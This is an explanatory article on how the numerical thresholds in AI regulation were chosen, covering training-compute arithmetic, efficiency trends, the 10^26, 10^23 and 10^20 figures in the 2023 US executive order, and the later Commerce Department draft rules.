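# How the numbers in AI regulation were chosen

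## What the numbers measure and how a number can be justified

Many rules on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only above a certain number, called a threshold. Some thresholds are sums of money, such as the cost of training an AI model or its developer's yearly revenue. A few concern a number of deaths, or how much faster AI research has become. The most widely discussed thresholds count arithmetic operations. A US executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. Governments, legislators, drafters of proposed treaties and AI companies have set thresholds since 2023, but only some of them gave reasons for their figures.

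### Training compute

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text cut into tokens (short words or pieces of words), has it predict each next token, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The computer does all of this by adding or multiplying two numbers at a time. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs in a training run is its training compute.

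Chipmakers quote a different quantity, FLOP per second, which is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running at full speed for a week, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

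For language models there is a shortcut that requires no knowledge of the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explains the 6. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in 2 operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds 4 more. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, because it typically takes less than 10% of the total computation. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the rule counts only the active ones.

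Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published all the figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is also the total Meta reported. The hardware provides a rough check. With 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips running together, Meta got about 400 trillion FLOP per second from each, or 41% of the chip's theoretical top speed (a share called utilisation). The whole cluster did about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so it would need 67 days of uninterrupted running to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A single A100 chip running at full speed would need about 3,800 years.

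The arithmetic for one training run is easy, but people disagree about which runs to add together. The EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data as well as the large initial run, known as pre-training, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training.

### Why regulators count operations

Regulators use training compute, which they can measure, as a proxy for the danger they care about, which they cannot. Its main attraction is that a developer knows it early, whereas a model's capabilities can be tested only once the model exists. Meta settled on a compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP before it trained its flagship model. It then trained many small models, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, and extrapolated from them to find the best way to use the full budget. The result was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta went on to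 build. A company that plans like this can tell a regulator in advance which side of a threshold its model will fall on.

Compute also has practical advantages. It combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily, according to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check it, because a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model.

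Training cost also rises with compute, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. They call that price optimistic, and they leave out salaries and everything beyond the final large run. Their estimate looks low even at that rent, because at the speed Meta got from its chips, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $12.5 million. The difference hardly matters for deciding whether a university laboratory falls under a rule, but it would matter a good deal to anyone converting a compute threshold into a dollar threshold.

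The claim that carries the most weight is that compute tracks capability. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, the size of a model's prediction errors, and found that it falls as a power law when compute rises:

loss ∝ (training compute)^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute, used well, cuts the loss by about 11%. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Meta's experience supports a link between compute and abilities as well. Meta used small runs and its older Llama 2 models to forecast the new model's score on ARC Challenge, a test of multiple-choice science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

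The curve is smooth, which makes it hard to use for choosing a threshold. Tripling the compute lowers the loss by about 5% from any point on the curve, so the curve gives no reason to think danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A sudden jump in a dangerous ability would better justify a number. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a sudden jump in a harmless ability, arithmetic. Early models in the GPT-3 line could barely do sums, and performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are products of all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, developers have mostly discovered the jumps after they happened, so the jumps are of little use to legislators writing laws for future models.

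Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because every link is loose, they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Recent models show how loose the links are. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, according to an article listed in *AI software progress* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Yet GPT-5 is clearly stronger, scoring 2.65 to GPT-4.5's 2.09 on a scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built from 38 tests in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, making it the largest known training run at the time. But it scores 2.51 on the same scale, level with OpenAI's o3, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors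 did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues conclude that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Developers now get more of their gains from later stages of training and from letting a model work longer on each question. The researchers still regard compute as the best proxy available before a model's release. Like Heim and Koessler, they argue that regulators should use it as a filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use tests and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. A crude proxy is good enough for that kind of filtering, but the case for a compute threshold weakens as the duties attached to it get heavier.

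### Why a fixed number goes out of date

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. At that pace, developers would reach a threshold set at ten times the compute of today's largest training run in about 17 months.

After the first model crosses a compute threshold, many more are expected to follow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. It projected around 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 (10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one) and more than 200 by 2030. Chip performance per dollar has also improved by 49% a year since 2023, so the same training run costs about a third less after one year,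 and a threshold that once applied only to the richest companies begins to apply to others.

Algorithmic efficiency, the capability achievable with a given amount of compute, has been rising. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every 8 months, which means it fell by a factor of nearly three each year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3.

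Newer estimates are mostly higher and no more certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues used their common scale to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Within families of Llama models that shared a training recipe, they found that each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 points. The best models improved by 0.297 points a year beyond what their compute explained. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score. The result depends heavily on which Llama family the 0.168 comes from, and the full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold.

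In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho reviewed the literature and gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked which model had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and estimated 16 to 60 times a year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held data and model size fixed and found 1.6 times a year.

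The table applies each estimate to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and shows how much compute would match it two years later.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 3 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 × 10^23 |
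| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 4 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^21 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out improvements in training data, which Ho suspects account for much of the progress. There may also be no single yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the gain from newer methods grew with the size of the training run. It attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the result is at best suggestive for current models trained with ten million times as much compute. But a legislator who wanted to write an automatic yearly reduction into a law would have no agreed rate to use.

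Growth in training runs and gains in efficiency also call for opposite corrections, so whether an old threshold is now too high or too low depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the handful of most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow. Erben and colleagues recommend this use, with a target of the top 10 to 20 models. If the threshold is instead meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, it has to fall as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that compute-based rules will probably stop working altogether once a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Heim and Koessler note that better methods and cheaper chips also bring smaller developers within range of the threshold, and that sparing them is a reason to raise it.

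### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler classify possible thresholds by where they fall relative to the frontier, meaning the most compute-intensive models of the day. In July 2024 they placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

A threshold above the frontier, then somewhere from 10^26 to 10^27, applies only to models that nobody has built yet. The abilities of these models are the hardest to predict, and hearing about them early gives a government some warning. Few companies have to comply. The risk is that an existing model is dangerous but goes unnoticed because it falls below the threshold.

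A threshold at the frontier covers the best current models. This makes sense if those models already show warning signs, or if a government would rather check a company's assurances than accept them. Setting the threshold below the frontier, at 10^24 to 10^25 in 2024, adds a margin of safety, but it also means paperwork for many developers whose models turn out to be harmless, and officials must read it. Heim and Koessler thought this very cautious for 2024 but possibly warranted later, if society adapts too slowly to what models can do. They also suggest allowing a margin of about a factor of ten for improvements developers make after pre-training, and setting the threshold higher where the duties are stricter.

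These positions change over time. A threshold of 10^26 was above the frontier in July 2024, but Grok-3 passed it seven months later. A drafter who wants a threshold to stay above the frontier has to keep raising it or tie it to something that moves, such as a fixed fraction of the largest run to date.

### Four questions for every number

A well-chosen number can still be out of date within two years, so the fairest way to judge it is by what the people who chose it could have known at the time. Four questions help with this, and they apply equally to revenue figures, death tolls and counts of operations.

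1. Was a reason stated? A stated reason is one that the people who set the number published. Where they published none, it may be possible to infer one, for instance from which models lay just above and just below the line, but an inferred reason remains a guess about motives.

2. Did the number catch the models or firms it was meant to catch when it was set? The answer depends on the intended position. A line above the frontier should catch nothing on its first day, while an empty list would be a failure for a line meant to cover the best existing models.

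3. Would a number three times higher or lower have served as well? Rounding to the nearest power of ten can by itself shift a figure by a factor of about three. With training runs growing fivefold a year, that factor is worth about eight months. If it would have made no difference to who was covered, the exact figure needs little defence. If it would have brought in or let out a particular company, the choice needs a better reason than roundness.

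4. Was there a way to change it? Heim and Koessler describe two: a fixed number that a regulator has the power and the duty to revise, and a number that moves by a rule written in advance. They would let the regulator overrule even the moving kind, because a formula cannot take account of what people later learn about which models are dangerous.

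## 2023: the 10^26 figure in the US executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required AI companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this as the first compute threshold in actual use. A group of researchers had first used the number as an example about four months earlier, in July, and a former White House official had recommended it to the Senate in September.

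### Proposals before the order

AI companies were asking for thresholds by May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI suggested a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" as a starting point for governing superintelligence. Microsoft thought a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper dated 6 July, mentions the figure of 10^26 in an appendix. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. They wanted governments to supervise, and perhaps license, models that could seriously threaten public safety. In the appendix they tried to define such models in law, but wrote that "we do not have a definite recommendation". One option was to presume that any general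 model trained with more than a certain amount of compute might be dangerous, and they gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. They also suggested that a regulator could exempt everything below "(say)" 10^26, so that small developers and academics would know the rules did not apply to them.

The white paper contains no calculation that leads to 10^26. A footnote estimates that the compute for a training run of this size would cost nearly $100 million or more, which fits the aim of sparing small developers. A second reason can be inferred from the authors' belief that no general model yet had sufficiently dangerous abilities. A threshold meant to cover only dangerous models therefore had to exceed the compute used to train any existing model, and 10^26 was the first power of ten that did.

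Anderljung and colleagues also foresaw that better methods would make models below the threshold more capable each year, so they suggested lowering it by a formula tied to new models' test scores, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation. They worried too that someone could take an openly released model from just under the threshold and train it past that point, so they proposed minimal duties for open models with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute. The order's thresholds included neither idea.

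Later in July the White House drew a similar line without using a number. Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. The text, reproduced in Digital Watch Observatory's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, limits the promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, and DALL-E 2 for images. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), read this as covering only the next generation. The think tank CNAS (2023), two of whose researchers had helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, pointed out that a new model only as capable as GPT-4 would not be covered. The drafters did not say how to measure "more powerful", so each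 company could judge its own model, whereas a limit on the number of operations would have removed that discretion.

In September, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research organisation RAND who had earlier worked on technology policy at the White House, made a firmer proposal. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that developers should have to protect their most advanced models against theft. He said the threshold could be 10^26 operations and gave a brief reason for the number, that it was "several times larger than any AI system made before".

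Alstott testified six weeks before Biden signed the order, and RAND helped draft it, though accounts differ on how much. A letter from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on Section 4, which contains the thresholds. RAND's spokesperson mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is openly hostile, and it wrongly claims that the order adopted all six of Alstott's proposals. Alstott wanted independent assessments before training and before release, modeled on the government's reviews of rocket launches, and suggested holding back models that failed, whereas the order asked companies for test results. Alstott's number was the same as the order's, which suggests that RAND is the most likely route by which 10^26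 reached the White House, but no published draft shows who wrote the figure in.

### The text of the order

The thresholds are in section 4.2(b) of the order (Federal Register, 2023). The preceding paragraph gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, their protection against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

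Biden left it to the Secretary to decide which models were large enough to report. The Secretary was to define the technical conditions "and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The order's own figures applied only "Until such technical conditions are defined":

- for models in general, a "quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations"
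- for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", more than 10^23 operations
- for computing clusters, a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second.

The order counted integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, so a developer could not keep operations out of the count by switching to a different kind of arithmetic. Section 4.2(c), which covers foreign customers who train models in American data centres, also used the 10^26 figure. There it helped identify models that might be useful for cyberattacks, again only until the Secretary chose a better test.

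The executive order's number was fairly easy to change, since the Commerce Department could do it without going back to the president. Yet the placeholder was still in use in September 2024, nearly a year after the order.

The threshold is a total number of operations, but many people misread it as a rate. CIO Dive, a trade publication, and the Associated Press both reported it as 10^26 operations per second, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes compute thresholds in operations per second. Meta's cluster of 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1 ran at about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so reaching 10^26 FLOP per second would take about 15 million such clusters.

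### Sparing current models and catching the next generation

Section 4.2 gives no reason for any of its figures. The usual explanation is that officials set the threshold to exclude existing models and cover the next generation. This explanation comes from remarks by unnamed officials around the time of the signing, and the two earliest reports of those remarks differ slightly.

In CIO Dive's report, a senior administration official said that, as far as they understood, no model then on sale would be covered, and called the measure "primarily forward-looking". The stronger claim, that the White House chose the number for this effect, comes from *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), a TIME article published two days after the signing. In it, Paul Scharre of CNAS recounts a virtual briefing he attended before the order came out. He says an official explained that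 the White House had set the threshold so that current models would escape it and the next generation of leading models probably would not. The evidence for this intention is one attendee's paraphrase of an anonymous official, but it is believable because it matches both the voluntary commitments of July and Alstott's testimony.

Whether the number did what the official wanted depends on GPT-4, the most capable public model of the day. OpenAI has not published its training compute. Henshall cites Epoch AI's estimate that it was about five times below the line, and Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, list an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP:

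10^26 ÷ (2.2 × 10^25) ≈ 4.5

Henshall also reports that Epoch AI found at the time that training compute was doubling every six months. At that rate, a 4.5-fold increase takes a little over two doublings, or about 13 months. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, so the first model above 10^26 would have been expected around April 2024.

It came ten months later than that. The table uses Gupta and colleagues' list of estimates, plus Meta's own figure for Llama 3.1.

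| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 4.5 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 26 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 26 |
| Gemini 1.5 | February 2024 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 |

The threshold exempted every existing model, as the official intended, but it failed to cover the next generation, at least the models released within a year. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would also have exempted everything on the market in October 2023, and it would have covered Gemini 1.5 four months later and Llama 3.1 after that. But it would have been only 1.4 times the figure for GPT-4, a thin margin given that this figure is an outsider's estimate. An official who had promised to leave existing models alone had some reason to prefer a wider margin, and a round power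 of ten is easier to explain. Nobody involved has said publicly that they considered 3 × 10^25.

### The lower figure for biology

Some AI models learn from the sequences of letters that represent DNA or proteins, much as a language model learns from text. Biologists use them to predict what a protein does or to design new ones. For models trained mainly on such data, Biden's order set the threshold at 10^23 operations, one thousandth of the general threshold.

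Neither the order nor the 2023 proposals behind 10^26 explain why the lower figure is 1,000 times smaller. Two of Alstott's six recommendations were about biosecurity, but they concerned companies that make synthetic DNA. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow models out of their definition because they thought a model built to find more toxic compounds or more virulent pathogens needed separate, more targeted rules.

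Two reasons can be inferred. One is that biology models were small, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed all of them by a wide margin. Meta's protein model ESM-2, released in 2022, took roughly 10^22 FLOP. The largest protein model of 2023 was probably xTrimoPGLM, from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, with 100 billion parameters and about a trillion training tokens. By the rule for language models, that comes to

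6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

or six times the biological threshold. On this estimate the biological line did not spare every existing model, as the general line did, although an American reporting duty would hardly have reached a Chinese developer. An American model followed in June 2024, when the company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, which it had trained with about 10^24 FLOP.

The other likely reason is that a biology model trains only on the subject that worries biosecurity experts, while a general model trains on everything from recipes to computer code. The same amount of compute should therefore produce more biological ability in a biology model. Gemma-7B, a small general language model from Google, took 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Gupta and colleagues' list. That is more than twice the biological threshold but one four-hundredth of the general one.

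Neither reason is specific to 10^23. A drafter could have used them equally well to defend 10^22, which would have covered models around the size of ESM-2, or 10^24, which would have excluded xTrimoPGLM. Biden also ordered the Defense Department to commission a National Academies study of how AI raises biological risks, including the risks from models trained on biological data. The White House chose the threshold before it had this study, which might have informed the choice.

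The argument that high training costs keep universities and small firms out of the rules also fails at this scale. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, so a run of 10^23 would cost about $70,000, which an ordinary research grant could cover. The biological threshold could therefore have applied to academic laboratories, which Anderljung and colleagues had hoped to exempt.

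The word "primarily" also causes problems. If it means more than half, a company could train a model with 10^25 FLOP, use 40% of that on biological sequences, and not have to report it, even though the biological part alone was 40 times the threshold. A company with a pure biology model might also have avoided reporting, because the duty applied only to dual-use foundation models, which by the order's definition are trained on "broad data" and have at least tens of billions of parameters. Few biology models in 2023 clearly fitted that description.

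### The charge that 10^26 was arbitrary

Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, including former homeland security secretary Janet Napolitano, called the 10^26 threshold arbitrary. They wrote that such numbers have "no basis in outcomes or technical reality".

Some of their evidence only weakly supports their conclusion. They compare two models on a task that requires picking out objects in pictures. UniLSeg, a specialized model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, a more general model with 3 billion, scored 73.4. This compares parameters, so it is weak evidence about training compute. They also report that in less than a year the best accuracy on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, rose from 81.8% to 84.4% among a group of models while the operations required fell by 42%, to 10.2 billion. But that is the number of operations needed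 to process a single image, which an A100 chip at full speed can do in about 30 millionths of a second. The examples do show that a small model with the right data can beat a much larger one at a particular job. If anything, this supports the biological threshold, the only model threshold in the order that depended on a model's training data.

Their other argument is harder to answer. They argued that some of the largest existing models were already good enough to be used for harm, and all of them fell below the American line. Alstott had said much the same in the testimony that proposed 10^26, telling senators that existing models could already help non-state groups carry out biological attacks capable of causing pandemics. Yet his threshold for security rules would have exempted all of those models. A line above GPT-4 makes sense if, as Anderljung and colleagues thought, no existing model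 was dangerous enough to need regulating. Given Alstott's view of existing models, it makes sense only as preparation for something worse.

By September 2024 the dispute had reached the general press. *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes Sara Hooker, who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere. In a paper that July, she had written that there was "no clear scientific support" for using measures of compute as a proxy for risk, and that compute thresholds as governments had set them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker is also one of the 24 authors listed on *Frontier AI Regulation*, which gave 10^26 as an example. This doesn't really contradict her criticism, because that paper states that not every author endorses every claim, and its appendix recommended no number.

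Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, granted that the measure had emerged in "good faith" but thought it was already becoming obsolete. He argued that developers were getting more out of smaller models, and that a modest model in very wide use could do more harm than a huge experimental one. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" and asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26 operations. The executive order set no such limit, since a company could train as large a model as it liked provided it reported the fact. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists had raised a more practical objection in 2023, telling Henshall that if reporting threatened their trade secrets, companies might work to get the same performance from slightly less compute and stay under the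 threshold.

In reply, Anthony Aguirre told the Associated Press that the count of operations "by general consensus is sort of the best thing we have". Aguirre is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws. He accepted that it was legitimate to criticise thresholds for not capturing exactly what regulators want, but called this a poor argument for doing nothing. His argument is a good defence of using compute, but it does not justify the choice of 10^26, since it would support 10^25 or 10^27 equally well.

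In the same report, the California state senator Scott Wiener, whose own bill used 10^26, defended the number. He argued that it excluded models already tested for highly hazardous abilities, which, on current evidence, "lack the ability to cause critical harm". Anderljung and colleagues had proposed the same exemption, and Wiener's version is supported by test results. His argument justifies setting the line somewhere above the tested models, but how far above remains a matter of judgement.

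The critics are right that nothing known in 2023 tied 10^26 operations to any particular danger. But the number was a reasonable marker for models larger than any then in existence, and exceeding it had limited consequences, since it only required a company to give the government information. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what the government would do if it learned that a model had failed its safety tests.

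### Revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to the White House, as Fortune (2025) reported. It had been in force for just under 15 months.

No model released in that time is known to have exceeded 10^26. In September 2024 the Associated Press reported that no publicly available model had done so, but that some companies had likely started building ones that would. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, the month after the revocation. Companies had been required to report planned and ongoing training as well as finished models, and a training run of that size takes months to prepare and carry out. So xAI was very probably working on a reportable model while the order still applied, and other companies may have been too.

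The 10^26 figure remained in use after the order ended. By July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) was describing it as the standard trigger for additional scrutiny, and state legislators were copying it into their own laws.

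## The 10^20 operations-per-second figure for computing clusters

Biden's order also required owners of very large AI computing clusters to report them, even if no one was using them to train a large model. A cluster is a group of computers wired together to share one job. The order set the reporting threshold at a computing speed of 10^20 operations per second. The Commerce Department kept this threshold when it drafted permanent rules in 2024, and a California bill copied it, but neither the order nor the draft rules give a reason for it.

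### The definition

The text in the Federal Register sets three conditions. A cluster had to be reported if its machines were

- "physically co-located", meaning that they all stood in the same data centre
- "transitively connected" by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second
- together capable of a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI".

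The networking condition distinguishes a training cluster from a building full of unrelated servers. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so slow links delay the training. "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of links joins them, even if no cable runs directly between them. Because the threshold applies to theoretical maximum speed, an owner could not get under it by running the chips slowly or leaving some idle.

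Companies, other organisations and individuals that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. Like the 10^26 figure for models, this definition was a placeholder until the Secretary of Commerce wrote another.

### Why the government wanted to know about machines

A government that relies only on developers' reports cannot easily notice when a developer fails to report. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats hardware as a second source of information. Officials can use a cluster's specifications to work out whether it could train a model of a given size, and can compare what a developer reports with what its machines could have done.

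Clusters this large are hard to hide. An H100 chip and its share of the server draw about 1.28 kilowatts, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), so 100,000 of them need about 128 megawatts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* quotes an estimate that only around 140 data centres drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023. But most large data centres contain ordinary servers, so an official could not tell from a satellite photograph which ones were suitable for training AI, but could find out from a report by the owner.

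Reporting clusters above this threshold would not reveal who was using the chips, since most developers rent them from cloud companies. Biden's order separately addressed part of this problem by directing the Commerce Department to draft a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

### What the figure meant in chips

The order does not specify what kind of arithmetic to count, and the choice can change the number of chips needed to reach the threshold by a factor of four. A chip works faster when each number uses fewer bits (binary digits). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers for training, and partly to 8-bit ones, between 2019 and 2025. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Its advertised speed doubles again with sparsity, a feature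 that lets the chip skip half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zeros in a set pattern.

| Way of counting | Operations per second for one H100 | H100s needed to reach 10^20 | Days for those chips to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 | 29 |
| 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 | 58 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 | 116 |

The last column assumes 16-bit training at 40% utilisation, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1. Meta's 16,384 chips were too few to reach the threshold by any of these counts.

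The week Biden signed the order, DatacenterDynamics noted in *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* that the order didn't specify numerical precision, and guessed that the White House meant 16-bit. Morrison Foerster also assumed 16-bit arithmetic in *The AI Executive Order*, telling clients that the threshold meant around 50,000 H100s. The firm used 1,979 trillion operations per second per chip, Nvidia's 16-bit figure with sparsity. Without sparsity, the figure is 989 trillion and the threshold is about 100,000 chips.

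### The connection with 10^26

A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At 40% utilisation, a cluster of this speed would take 29 days to train a model at the threshold. This suggests that officials started from that threshold and asked what sort of machine could train such a model in about a month. The reason is inferred, since the calculation does not appear in the order, the White House's later summary or the Commerce Department's draft rules.

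The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) states the figure's purpose, saying that companies had to report "large computing clusters able to train these systems", meaning the most powerful models. The order also used the figure in its interim test for foreign customers' models, which covered a model only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster of 10^20 operations per second.

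For that purpose 10^20 was too high, at least if officials were counting 16-bit operations. A smaller cluster can train the same model by running for longer, and developers do train for longer than a month. Llama 3.1 needed the equivalent of 67 days of continuous training. In that time, a cluster with a top speed of 4.3 × 10^19 could reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, and its owner would not have had to report it. The gap mattered more for foreign customers, because the order's test for them required both a model above 10^26 operations and a cluster above 10^20 operations per second. A customer could train a model well above the first threshold on a cluster just below the second and fall outside the test.

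### The proposed rule of September 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. On 11 September it published a draft of permanent rules in the Federal Register (2024). The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence, so BIS gave military reasons for the rules. It said it wanted to know how many American companies had the hardware to develop dual-use models, so that it could judge whether the government needed to stimulate development for the defence industry. In BIS's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez spoke more broadly of understanding "the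 capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems".

BIS kept both 10^26 and 10^20, and left biological models for a separate survey. It changed several of the conditions around the cluster figure:

- The networking speed rose from over 100 to over 300 gigabits per second.
- Owners were to calculate the top speed "without sparsity".
- The machines no longer had to be in a single data centre.
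- A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, which is how chipmakers already count.

BIS did not explain why it chose 300. A plausible reason is that this kind of network equipment comes in standard speeds of 100, 200 and 400 gigabits per second, and Nvidia's H100 servers use the fastest. The original wording, "over 100", excluded machines with 100-gigabit links, such as the University of South Carolina's research cluster described in *Hyperion* (2026). The new figure also excluded those with 200-gigabit links. The change probably made little difference. The eight A100 chips that the university added in 2020 have a combined speed of 5 × 10^15 operations per second, one 20,000th of the threshold, and anyone who can afford 100,000 H100s is unlikely to choose slower links to save money.

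The sparsity change ruled out a threshold of 25,000 chips, but BIS still did not name a precision, so the threshold could be either 100,000 chips or 50,000. The 25,000 count had best served the stated purpose, since that many H100s can train a model that takes 10^26 operations in about four months.

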